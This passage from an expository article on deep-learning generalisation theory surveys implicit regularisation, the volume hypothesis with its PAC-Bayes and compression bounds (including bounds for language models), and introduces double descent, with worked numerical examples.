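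Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and target 5. A pair of weights fits it exactly if w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The pairs (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all satisfy this. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero can move only along the direction (1, 2), so it stops at (1, 2). This solution has length √5, or about 2.24, while (5, 0) has length 5.

The solution depends on both the starting point and the algorithm. From (3, 0), gradient descent goes to (3.4, 0.8), the exact fit nearest to that point. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, reaches (0, 2.5) if it starts at (0, 0) and first changes the weight with the steeper slope.

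A small solution can still predict badly. If the true weights are (5, 0), the solution (1, 2) predicts 1 for the new input (1, 0) instead of 5. But the length of the smallest solution depends on the labels. Suppose there are three weights and two similar inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0). If both labels are 1, the smallest solution is (1, 0, 0), which has length 1. If the labels are 1 and −1, it is (1, −20, 0), which has length about 20. Generalisation bounds based on the size of the weights are much weaker in the second case. A norm can therefore meet the requirement that Zhang and colleagues set, because it can differ between true and random labels.

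### The widest margin

Classifiers usually train on a different loss, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y w·x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. If some w classifies every training example correctly, making w longer always lowers the loss, so no finite w minimises it. The weights grow without limit, but the predicted classes depend only on their direction.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the one with the largest margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. This holds from any starting point, provided that the steps are small enough. After t steps,

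w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with yₙ ŵ·xₙ ≥ 1 for every example, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset.

This is because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−y w·x). If y w·x is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much. As the weights grow, only the examples nearest the boundary still matter, and w becomes a weighted sum of them, which is also the form of the largest-margin direction.

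Gradient descent converges very slowly to the largest-margin direction. The distance to it shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, while the loss falls as 1/t. Halving the distance can therefore require increasing the number of steps from 1,000 to 1,000,000, which makes the loss a thousand times smaller. This could explain why a classifier sometimes keeps improving after its training loss is close to zero.

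Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 9.1% at epoch 400, when it still misclassified 0.07% of the training images. By epoch 4,000 it made no training errors, but held-out error had fallen only to 8.9%. Most of the improvement came before the network fitted its training set perfectly. The loss on held-out images more than doubled over the run, because the growing weights made the network assign higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers.

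A classifier may not need to get close to the limit. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) cites a proof by Ohad Shamir that gradient descent reaches a large margin on most training examples much earlier, which is enough for good generalisation. The limit also depends on the algorithm. Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, converged to a different boundary in one of the experiments by Soudry and colleagues.

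The known results for deeper networks are weaker. They cover homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. This includes many ReLU networks but not ResNets. Once the loss is low enough, gradient descent with very small steps approaches a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin relative to the size of all the weights. A direction can satisfy these conditions without having the largest margin, just as a function can have zero slope at a point that isn't its minimum.

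### Why large singular values grow first

Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones. One method writes the matrix as a product W₂W₁ and trains both factors by gradient descent, which amounts to training a two-layer linear network. Gunasekar and colleagues tried this method on a closely related task, reconstructing 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2 from 300 measurements. They did not limit the rank, so many wrong matrices also fitted the measurements. Gradient descent still came close to the correct matrix when it started near zero and took small steps.

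Low rank results from the way the factors multiply. Follow a single singular value σ in a product of N layers, and suppose that each layer contributes an equal factor u, so that σ = u^N. Let g be the rate at which the loss would fall if σ increased. Gradient descent then changes each factor at the rate g u^(N−1), and the N factors together give

dσ/dt = N g u^(2N−2) = N g σ^(2−2/N).

Arora and colleagues derive the same exponent for full matrices. With one layer the exponent is 0, so a singular value's size doesn't affect how fast it grows. With two layers it is 1, so the singular value grows in proportion to its current size, as with compound interest.

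Suppose two singular values start at 0.001 and have targets of 10 and 1. With two layers, the first reaches half its target at time 0.46, when the second has grown only to about 0.0025. The second reaches half its target at time 3.45. With a single layer, both would get halfway at time 0.69. If the large singular values are enough to fit the known entries, the error disappears and the small ones stop growing, which leaves a low-rank matrix.

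Extra layers strengthen the effect. When Arora and colleagues completed 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 from few known entries, products of three or four layers were much more accurate than products of two. With more known entries, all depths did well.

Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent, when started from values close to zero, finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. But Arora and colleagues found that, when few entries were known, gradient descent ended at matrices with a lower effective rank and a larger nuclear norm than the conjecture predicts.

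A 2 × 2 matrix shows how rank and nuclear norm can conflict. Suppose the first row is 1, 2 and the second row is 2 followed by a blank. Filling in 4 makes the second row twice the first, so the rank is 1 and the nuclear norm is 5. Filling in 1 gives rank 2, but the singular values are 3 and 1, so the nuclear norm is only 4.

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) showed that, under some assumptions, training two factors from tiny initial values is equivalent to a greedy procedure that raises the rank only when it can't otherwise reduce the error. In this example, the procedure fills in 4. The paper also gave counterexamples to the nuclear-norm conjecture.

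### Simple functions first

Something similar happens in networks with nonlinear functions. In 2019, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's success a simpler classifier can account for. Let F be the network's prediction, L the prediction of a linear classifier, and Y the true label. Their measure is

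μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

where I(F; Y) is the information that F gives about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is the information it adds for someone who already knows L.

In the experiments, networks learned two-class problems, such as telling animals from objects in CIFAR-10, without weight decay, dropout or early stopping. At first, a linear classifier accounted for almost all of the network's success. The network later did better than any linear classifier, but it kept what it had learned first. The amount of its performance that the linear classifier explained, μ, didn't fall even after the network had fitted the whole training set.

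Any two fairly accurate classifiers agree on many images, but the network and the linear classifier agreed more than their accuracy alone would explain. In a task that split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels at the end of the first stage. An equally accurate classifier with randomly placed errors would have accounted for 31%. Convolutional networks with two, four and six layers likewise accounted for successive stages in the training of an 18-layer network, although the later stages overlapped more. Nakkiran and colleagues left open why this order occurs and which measure of complexity describes it.

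In 2018, Rahaman and colleagues and, separately, Zhiqin John Xu reported that networks tend to fit the low-frequency (slowly varying) parts of a function before the high-frequency ones. In the lazy regime, where a network behaves like a linear model in its parameters, each pattern in the errors shrinks at a rate set by an eigenvalue of JJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian. Smooth patterns usually have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. If the eigenvalue falls as 1/k² with frequency k, a wave with ten times the frequency takes a hundred times as long to learn. Learning smooth patterns first helps when the true function is smooth and the noise is jagged, but it delays learning when the true function varies rapidly.

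Learning a simple rule first is useful only if the network keeps the rule while fitting the remaining examples. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can do this. In their model, an input's first coordinate equals its label, except in a share p of cases where the sign is wrong. The input also has a 1 in one other coordinate, chosen at random from a very large set. Two training examples almost never share this extra coordinate, so the classifier can use it to memorise each exception separately. A new example's extra coordinate was nearly always 0 throughout training, so the first coordinate determines the predicted class. Training accuracy approaches 100%, while accuracy on new data approaches 1 − p.

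The starting weights have to be small for this to work. Training never changes the weights on unused coordinates, so large random starting values there would drown out the first coordinate.

### Directions that training learns slowly or never

Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calculated how such directions affect the error on new data. In their basic model, a linear student learns from a linear teacher whose outputs contain noise. They describe the weights along the eigenvectors of the training inputs' correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue λ of this matrix measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. In suitable units of time, the expected squared error of the student's weight in one direction is

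(s² + s₀²) e^(−2λt) + (σ²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))²,

where s², s₀² and σ² are the variances of the teacher's weights, the student's starting weights and the noise. The first term is what the student has yet to learn, and the second is the noise it has fitted. With s² = 1, s₀² = 0 and σ² = 0.2, the error changes as follows:

| Eigenvalue λ | Start | t = 5 | t = 100 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
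| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.95 | 8.1 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The direction with eigenvalue 0.01 eventually does the most damage, because the inputs vary so little along it that fitting the noise requires a very large weight. But the student learns this direction slowly, so stopping at t = 5 avoids almost all the damage. Stopping then also leaves any real signal in that direction mostly unlearned.

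With N weights and P examples, where N is larger than P, at least N − P directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Advani and colleagues call these directions the frozen subspace, because gradient descent never changes the weights there. Extra parameters enlarge the frozen subspace without giving the model more ways to fit noise. The frozen weights keep their starting values, which is another reason to start with small weights.

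Extra parameters also help when training runs to the end. For random Gaussian inputs, with N weights and P examples, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is about (1 − √(P/N))². It rises from 0.086 with twice as many weights as examples to 0.60 with twenty times as many, so the slow, damaging directions disappear. Near N = P, some eigenvalues are almost zero and overfitting is worst, which produces the peak in double descent. These formulas apply to linear models, but Advani and colleagues saw the same qualitative behaviour in simulations of nonlinear networks and on MNIST.

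### Starting from a bad solution

If SGD found simple solutions from any starting point, what a network had learned before wouldn't matter. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested this by training networks on random labels first and then on the true ones. For the first stage, they copied each training image several times, blanked out some pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label.

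A ResNet18 that began this way still fitted all the true CIFAR-10 labels with plain SGD, but it classified only 56.0% of test images correctly. From an ordinary random start, the same training gave 84.8%. Adding standard training methods closed most or all of the gap:

| Training on the true labels | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
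| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had thought. The momentum result complicates this conclusion, because momentum alone nearly closed the gap. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next and adds neither a penalty nor new data, so changing the algorithm was enough to get the network away from the bad solution.

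Plain SGD moved the weights much less when it started from a network already trained on random labels than when it started from random weights, with relative distances of 0.21 and 0.95. This resembles the linear problem, where gradient descent goes to the nearest exact fit. The experiment rules out the claim that plain SGD finds simple solutions from any starting point. It is compatible with the narrower claim that SGD finds solutions near where it starts, and that an ordinary random start happens to have good ones nearby.

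### Training without random batches

Another version of this view credits the randomness of SGD's small batches. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed it by computing every gradient from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. With the settings used for SGD, a ResNet-18 did badly, but changes to the training brought its accuracy almost exactly back to the SGD level:

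| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also limiting the size of each step | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also adding a gradient penalty and doubling the step size | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The gradient penalty imitates an effect of SGD that earlier theorists had worked out. With small but finite steps of size η, SGD approximately follows the gradient of a modified loss,

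L(θ) + (η/4) × the average of |∇L_B(θ)|² over the batches B.

Suppose two batches have gradients of +3 and −3 for some weight. The full gradient is zero, so full-batch descent would not change the weight, but the average squared gradient is 9. The extra term penalises this average, so it favours settings where each batch is separately close to a minimum. When Geiping and colleagues added this penalty to SGD, accuracy hardly changed (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already favoured such settings.

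These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. With a fixed set of ten altered copies per image instead, full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. With no altered copies, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% at its default settings and 90.07% after tuning.

Random batches aren't necessary for good generalisation, at least on CIFAR-10. Implicit regularisation may still be necessary, because gradient descent without noise also favours some solutions over others, and the added penalty imitates a bias of SGD. The training also included weight decay.

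Even without noise, the step size η makes gradient descent favour flat minima. If the loss near a minimum is ½hw², each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so w shrinks only if the curvature h is below 2/η. With η = 0.1, gradient descent can't settle at a minimum where the curvature exceeds 20. Flatter minima often generalise better, but Vardi notes that the same function can have both flat and sharp parameter settings. This makes it hard to translate a preference for flat minima into a preference for simple functions.

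### Simple solutions without duplicate neurons

Condensation from small starting weights is one form of implicit regularisation, because gradient descent aligns the neurons without any penalty term. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that small starting weights can make the neurons align in two directions, so that the network becomes the linear classifier with the largest margin, whatever its width. The proof covers networks with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant instead of replacing them with zero. It also assumes that a linear boundary separates the two classes and that for every training input x, the training set also contains −x with the opposite label.

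A simple solution need not have the largest margin. For any linearly separable dataset, adding only three suitably chosen points can make the network converge to a linear classifier with a smaller margin than the network could have achieved.

The example of 100 neurons with different biases showed that low rank doesn't require duplicate neurons, and small norms don't either. In the lazy regime, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest change from the starting weights, but the neurons keep their scattered directions. Splitting a neuron into copies can also leave the total norm unchanged. A ReLU neuron with output weight 1 and an input weight vector of length 1 has squared weights that add up to 2. Two copies, each with output weight 1/√2 and an input weight vector of length 1/√2, together compute the same function, and their squared weights also add up to 2.

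For nonlinear networks trained on squared error, there may be no simple quantity that gradient descent minimises. Vardi describes a proof that this holds even for a single ReLU neuron starting from zero, because any function of the weights that gradient descent always minimised would have to be constant, except possibly at zero. The norm of the weights is still a rough guide, because when training reaches an exact fit, the norm is at most twice the smallest that could fit the data exactly. Vardi also cites a result that two-layer ReLU networks have no general preference for low-rank weights on small datasets, so the preference found in matrix factorisation doesn't automatically carry over.

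Theorists have recently worked out some nonlinear cases in more detail. The 2026 theorem by Tsikouras and colleagues, in which ReLU neurons align while learning a linear function, is one example. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, analyse networks whose neurons square their weighted sums. If two neurons have weighted sums u and v, then

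u² + v² = ((u + v)/√2)² + ((u − v)/√2)²,

so one can replace both neurons with mixtures of them and leave the function unchanged. A student network that imitates a teacher of this kind therefore has a continuous family of exact solutions. Bocchi and colleagues find that SGD with small steps goes to the one nearest its random start. Having more neurons than the teacher only modestly shortened the early period of slow progress.

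With six student neurons and three teacher neurons, each student neuron in an exact solution is a mixture of the teacher's three directions. The mixtures generally differ, so the student neurons need not be copies of one another. But all these solutions compute the teacher's function, so the choice among them doesn't affect predictions. The student also trains on each example only once, so it has no fixed training set to memorise.

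## Third view: most settings that fit the data compute simple functions

Under the volume hypothesis, networks generalise well because most parameter settings that fit the training data also predict well on new data. This differs from the implicit regularisation view, which attributes good generalisation to the path gradient descent takes through the space of parameter settings.

### One function, many settings

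Different parameter settings often give a network the same function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the parameter-function map, which takes each setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with it. Some functions have far more settings than others. If every function had the same number, a setting chosen at random from those that fit the training data would predict new labels no better than chance.

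The tiny network f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ReLU(w₂x) shows why. If each of its four weights can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 settings but only 13 different functions. Of these settings, 29 compute the zero function, 10 compute ReLU(x), 2 compute x and 1 computes 2ReLU(x).

A neuron contributes nothing if either of its weights is zero, which happens in 5 of its 9 settings. The network can compute ReLU(x) in 2 × 5 = 10 ways, because either neuron can compute it while the other contributes nothing. It can compute x, which equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), in only 2 ways, because both neurons need exact weights and the only choice is which neuron computes which term. A function is "simple" here if it needs few weights. By that standard a straight line is more complex than a line with a kink, so what counts as simple depends partly on the architecture.

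### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a larger network, with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The network can compute almost all of them.

They drew up to 10 billion random settings and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared in roughly 1% of draws. If all functions were equally likely, its probability would have been 3 × 10⁻³⁹. If this formula holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. That figure is an extrapolation, since 10 billion draws can cover only about ten orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution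 of the random weights made little difference.

To measure complexity, they used a Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns in the string, as file compression does. All the common functions had low complexity. This agrees with an upper limit from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that a random setting computes f, K(f) approximates the length of its shortest description, and a and b don't depend on f. The limit prevents complex functions from being common, but it doesn't guarantee that simple ones are. The evidence for that comes from sampling.

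### Weakening the preference for simplicity

A preference for simple functions might accompany good generalisation without causing it. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying the preference in tanh networks, where larger random weights make complex functions more common. In ReLU networks, the size of the weights hardly affects the preference.

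They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training half, and one picked uniformly at random does no better than chance on the rest. When the target function was simple, networks whose random starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer errors than those with a standard deviation of 8. Both did badly on very complex targets. Larger starting weights also raised the test error of tanh networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

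The preference for simple functions has to be strong to outweigh the number of complex ones. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their combined probability is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). With α = 1, a random network is equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. With α = 0.8, a complexity of 100 is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as likely as a complexity of 20. In the networks with large weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, yet most random draws gave complex ones.

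Mingard and colleagues also capped complexity, discarding every function above the cap. For a learner equally likely to produce any function that fit the data, the error rose steadily as they raised the cap. For the networks with small weights, raising the cap beyond the target's complexity barely changed the error, because those networks rarely computed the more complex functions even when the cap allowed them.

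The size of the random weights also sets where training starts, so it could affect gradient descent in other ways. Mingard and colleagues addressed this by predicting the complexity of the trained networks from how often random networks have each complexity and how well functions of that complexity can fit the data. The predictions matched the main trends for both sizes of weight. The image datasets were too large for this calculation, so the evidence there is less direct.

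### From probability to error

The probability of fitting the data by chance gives an estimate of the error on new data. Suppose someone draws random settings until one fits all n training examples. If each draw succeeds with probability p, this takes about 1/p draws. The draws could all have taken place before anyone saw the data, so the data only select from a list of about 1/p functions fixed in advance. Putting M = 1/p into the earlier bound for a list of M functions gives roughly

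error on new data ≤ (log(1/p) + log(1/δ)) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Because p enters through its logarithm, it can be extremely small. If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and there are 10,000 examples, the bound is about 2.3%, although a random search would need some 10¹⁰⁰ draws.

The bound becomes useless when the labels are random, as Zhang and colleagues require of any measure of generalisation. Any fixed function matches n random binary labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so p averages 2⁻ⁿ over all labellings. The term log(1/p)/n therefore averages at least log 2, about 0.69, which is above the 50% error rate of guessing.

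Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, made the argument rigorous. The number of draws depends on the training data, but allowing for this adds only a small term. Let p̃ be the probability that a random setting computes the true function exactly. Such a setting fits every possible training set, so p is never smaller than p̃. They prove that

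n ≥ (log(1/p̃) + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for a random fit to have an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Beyond that point, the share of fits with a larger error shrinks exponentially as examples are added. This is the volume hypothesis in a provable form, provided that p̃ isn't too small.

Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier estimated p for real images, using a closely related PAC-Bayes bound. PAC-Bayes bounds compare a distribution over functions chosen before seeing the data with one chosen afterwards. For random fits, this comparison reduces to log(1/p). The tasks had two classes and 10,000 training examples:

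| Dataset | Convolutional: test error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: test error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty, and they rose with the true error when the experimenters corrupted some labels. On CIFAR-10, though, they were close to the 50% error expected from guessing. They are estimates, not guarantees, because p came from a Gaussian-process approximation and the networks were trained with variants of SGD rather than drawn at random.

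### Small networks inside large ones

Turning the argument into a theorem about networks requires a lower limit on p̃. Buzaglo and colleagues find one by assuming that a narrow "teacher" network computes the true function and that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero. A wide "student" network computes the same function if some of its neurons copy the teacher's and the rest have output weights of zero. The input weights of those unused neurons can then take any of the Q values.

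Suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has 5 hidden neurons, the student has 1,000, and Q is 16. Without biases, the student has 101,000 weights. Matching the teacher fixes the 500 input weights of five student neurons and all 1,000 output weights, and leaves 99,500 weights free. A random setting therefore matches with probability at least 16⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, so log(1/p̃) is at most 1,500 × log 16, or about 4,160. About 83,000 examples then guarantee an error below 5% with 95% confidence. If all 101,000 weights had to be fixed, the same guarantee would require 5.6 million examples.

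In deeper networks, the cost depends on the teacher's width multiplied by the student's. It falls if each neuron also has an adjustable scale, because setting that one number to zero switches the neuron off. The bound then becomes

log(1/p̃) ≤ Σ (d*_l d*_(l−1) + 2d_l) log Q,

where d*_l and d_l are the widths of layer l in the teacher and the student. Student width now adds to the cost instead of multiplying it.

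The theorem applies only if a suitable teacher exists, though nobody has to find it. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that, to guarantee the 30% error ResNet18 achieves on ImageNet, the teacher could have only an eighth as many channels per layer as ResNet18, or about 241,000 parameters. It would also have to label every image correctly. They could not check whether such a network exists.

### Deep lifts

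With continuous weights, the counting breaks down. The settings that copy a teacher exactly have zero volume, just as a line has zero area. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solve this by also counting settings that copy it approximately. They start with a small network of width w and depth d that computes the target function, and extend it to the depth D of the large network. In each layer of the large network, which has width W, w neurons imitate the small one and the others stay off:

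- The weights among the w imitating neurons stay within a small distance of the originals.
- The weights from those neurons into the extra ones are tiny, and the extra neurons have strongly negative biases, so their ReLUs output zero.
- The weights leaving the extra neurons are free, because they only multiply zeros.

This restricts about wW weights per layer, or wWD in total, out of roughly W²D. If each restriction leaves a fraction 1/q of a weight's range, these settings fill about q^(−wWD) of the whole space, and the logarithm needed for the error bound is wWD log q. Log q can grow in proportion to d, because a deeper network can amplify small changes in its weights. For a setting drawn evenly from those that fit the data, the error is therefore at most on the order of

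wdWD / n,

leaving out logarithms and constants. Error here means the share of new inputs on which the output misses the target by more than a tolerance τ.

If W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 2, then wdWD is 200,000. The network has roughly 9 million parameters, made up of W²(D − 1) + WD weights and biases plus those for its inputs and outputs. On this simplified count, the bound becomes informative above 200,000 examples and falls to 10% at 2 million, at which point the network is still overparameterised.

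However, the omitted factors are large. With weights between −1 and 1, ten inputs in the same range and τ = 0.01, the logarithmic factor in the theorem is about 58. That raises the threshold to 5.8 million examples, not counting a further constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. The theorem is more useful for showing how the requirement scales than for predicting how many examples a real network needs.

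The bound also gets worse as the network gets wider, whereas real networks usually improve. It can explain why surplus neurons do so little harm, but not why they help. It also doesn't support the idea that neurons become near-copies of one another, since the construction switches off the surplus neurons. The construction only sets a minimum for the volume of good settings, so a typical random fit may look different from it.

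The basic theorem assumes that the small network matches the target to within τ/2 on every possible input, that all weights stay within a fixed range, and that the labels contain no errors. The bound adapts to the smallest such network, and no one needs to know its size. Madhow and Wang also extend the result to targets that small networks match on most inputs, such as a function that jumps from 0 to 1.

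### When some labels are wrong

A network that fits corrupted labels has to be wrong at those points, so no network can both compute the target everywhere and fit the data. For this case, Madhow and Wang add a device to the small network that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted example and zero at the others. The combined network fits all the labels and still agrees with the target almost everywhere. With m corrupted labels, the bound becomes roughly

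W(wD + m)d / n.

In the example, wD is 100, so 100 corrupted labels double the bound. The device appears only in the proof, and a random fit need not contain anything like it. The theorem lets an adversary choose which labels to change, as long as the changes are limited in size. To allow this, the large network needs a wider range of possible weights and extra width to hold the spikes.

If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, more data does not bring the bound below roughly Wε. At a width of 1,000, the bound is informative only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. It is therefore uninformative for the experiments in which networks fitted CIFAR-10 with a fifth or more of the labels randomised and still classified many new images correctly.

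With perfect labels, a random fit can sometimes recover the target exactly. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove that this takes at most

(dimension of the parameter space) − (dimension of the set of correct settings) + 1

examples. Each new example removes at least one dimension from the settings that fit, until only correct ones remain, apart from exceptions with zero probability. For instance, if a network computes abx and the target is 2x, the parameter space has two dimensions and the correct settings form a curve, ab = 2, with one dimension. Two examples are therefore enough. If a larger network adds as many dimensions to the correct set as to the whole space, it needs no more examples than before. The proof requires smooth functions such as tanh, which excludes ReLU, and targets known with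 unlimited precision.

### Wilson's case for the older theory

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. One can give a model great flexibility as long as it also has a soft preference for simple solutions, meaning one that ranks solutions without ruling any out. Wilson illustrates this with polynomials whose higher-order coefficients carry a heavier penalty:

loss = error on the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1.

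With γ = 2, the penalty on the coefficient of x¹⁵ is 16,384 times the penalty on an equal coefficient of x. On three regression problems, Wilson compared a penalised 15th-order polynomial with an unpenalised one and with a quadratic. The penalised version did at least as well as the others at every training set size. A 150th-order version fitted a smooth curve to simple data and could still fit pure noise. The penalty here is explicit, so the example shows that the recipe works but not that neural networks follow it.

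The supporting theory is the earlier bound with a weight P(h) for each function h, known as the countable-hypothesis bound. Its proof takes only a few steps. For a single function fixed in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Allow function h to fail with probability P(h)δ. Since the weights add up to at most 1, the total chance of failure is at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) = P(h)δ and solving for t gives the bound. If h has a code of C bits, one can take P(h) = 2^(−C), and then

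expected error ≤ training error + √((C log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 26 percentage points for a model that compresses to 10,000 bits, as calculated earlier. The term falls to 10 points if the model compresses to about 1,440 bits. Above about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, the bound gives no information. A million uncompressed 32-bit weights take 32 million bits, well above that limit.

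The volume argument is a special case in which P(h) is the probability that a random setting computes h. *Bayes Complexity of Learners vs Overfitting* (2023) develops this idea for continuous weights. It defines a function's complexity by how much of the parameter space approximately represents it, and derives a PAC-Bayes-like bound from this definition.

Wilson also uses volume to suggest why larger models compress better. Flat solutions, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss, may fill a larger share of the weight space as a network grows. They are easier to compress because their weights don't have to be stored precisely. This explanation is still a conjecture, and like other arguments from flatness, it has to deal with the fact that the same function can have both flat and sharp settings.

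### Bounds for language models

For large language models, it is hard to find a short enough code. Rounding each weight to a few bits gives a code whose length grows with the number of weights, however little the model has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) compresses the training process instead.

Their method trains a "student" model using a "teacher" that learns from real text. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate training samples, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce. A selection rule picks one candidate so that the picks follow the teacher's distribution, and the code records only its number. The student then trains on that sample. Anyone with the student's starting weights, the random seed and the recorded numbers can rebuild the trained student exactly. Each step lengthens the code by roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence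 between teacher and student, in bits. This divergence measures how much their predictions differ, so a step adds almost nothing when they agree.

Qiu and colleagues calculated the length of the code without producing it, because choosing the samples would take far too long. They tested models trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for making the best use of computing power. The codes came to about one bit per parameter, and larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. The best earlier bounds, from 2025, used four bits per parameter. The new bounds were tighter for models with a billion parameters, even assuming that rounding to four bits lost no accuracy.

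The main part of the bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss is

C log V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where C is the code length in bits times log 2, divided by the number of training tokens, V is the number of possible tokens, and Σ measures how much the loss varies. With one bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, C is 0.035. If V is 50,000, the first term is about 0.37, compared with 1.5 for four-bit weights. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, so both figures are informative.

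Larger models also reached the same loss with a shorter total code, even though they had up to about 100 times as many parameters. This is strong evidence that extra parameters can make the learned function simpler. Part of the advantage may come from the method, because a larger student also spends more computation compressing its own training data.

The guarantee covers the student, which only approximates an ordinarily trained model. These models are also not overparameterised, since they have 20 training tokens per parameter. The closest test of memorisation repeated a set of 100 million tokens. Training loss kept falling, but the bound was tightest after about one pass and then got worse, because the code grew faster than the loss fell.

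Other recent bounds are not based on a model's full set of weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses only the weight changes from further training on tasks with checkable answers. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives bounds for the choice of a prompt, and notes that many standard PAC-Bayes bounds on language-model weights still give no information.

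### Certifying simplicity and explaining it

A compression bound shows that a trained network is simple but doesn't explain how it became so. As the 2026 work on reinforcement learning points out, PAC-Bayes bounds don't restrict how the function is selected. A network that compresses to 10,000 bits gets the same guarantee whether its weights were found by gradient descent, found by random search or set by hand.

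According to the volume hypothesis, simple functions fill so much of the space of settings that fit the data that a search is likely to end at one. But the theorems by Buzaglo and colleagues and by Madhow and Wang apply to settings drawn at random, and gradient descent doesn't choose settings that way. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, plain SGD reached a fit that generalised badly when it started from a network trained on random labels. If such fits are as rare as the volume hypothesis implies, SGD reached one because it started nearby. The hypothesis therefore explains ordinary training only if training starts in a typical place and isn't strongly biased towards the rare bad fits.

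## Fourth view: double descent and the benefit of extra parameters

The volume theorems don't explain why larger networks usually predict better. Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. The first fall and the rise form the U-shaped curve of statistics textbooks. Test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit its training set exactly, and then falls as the model grows further.

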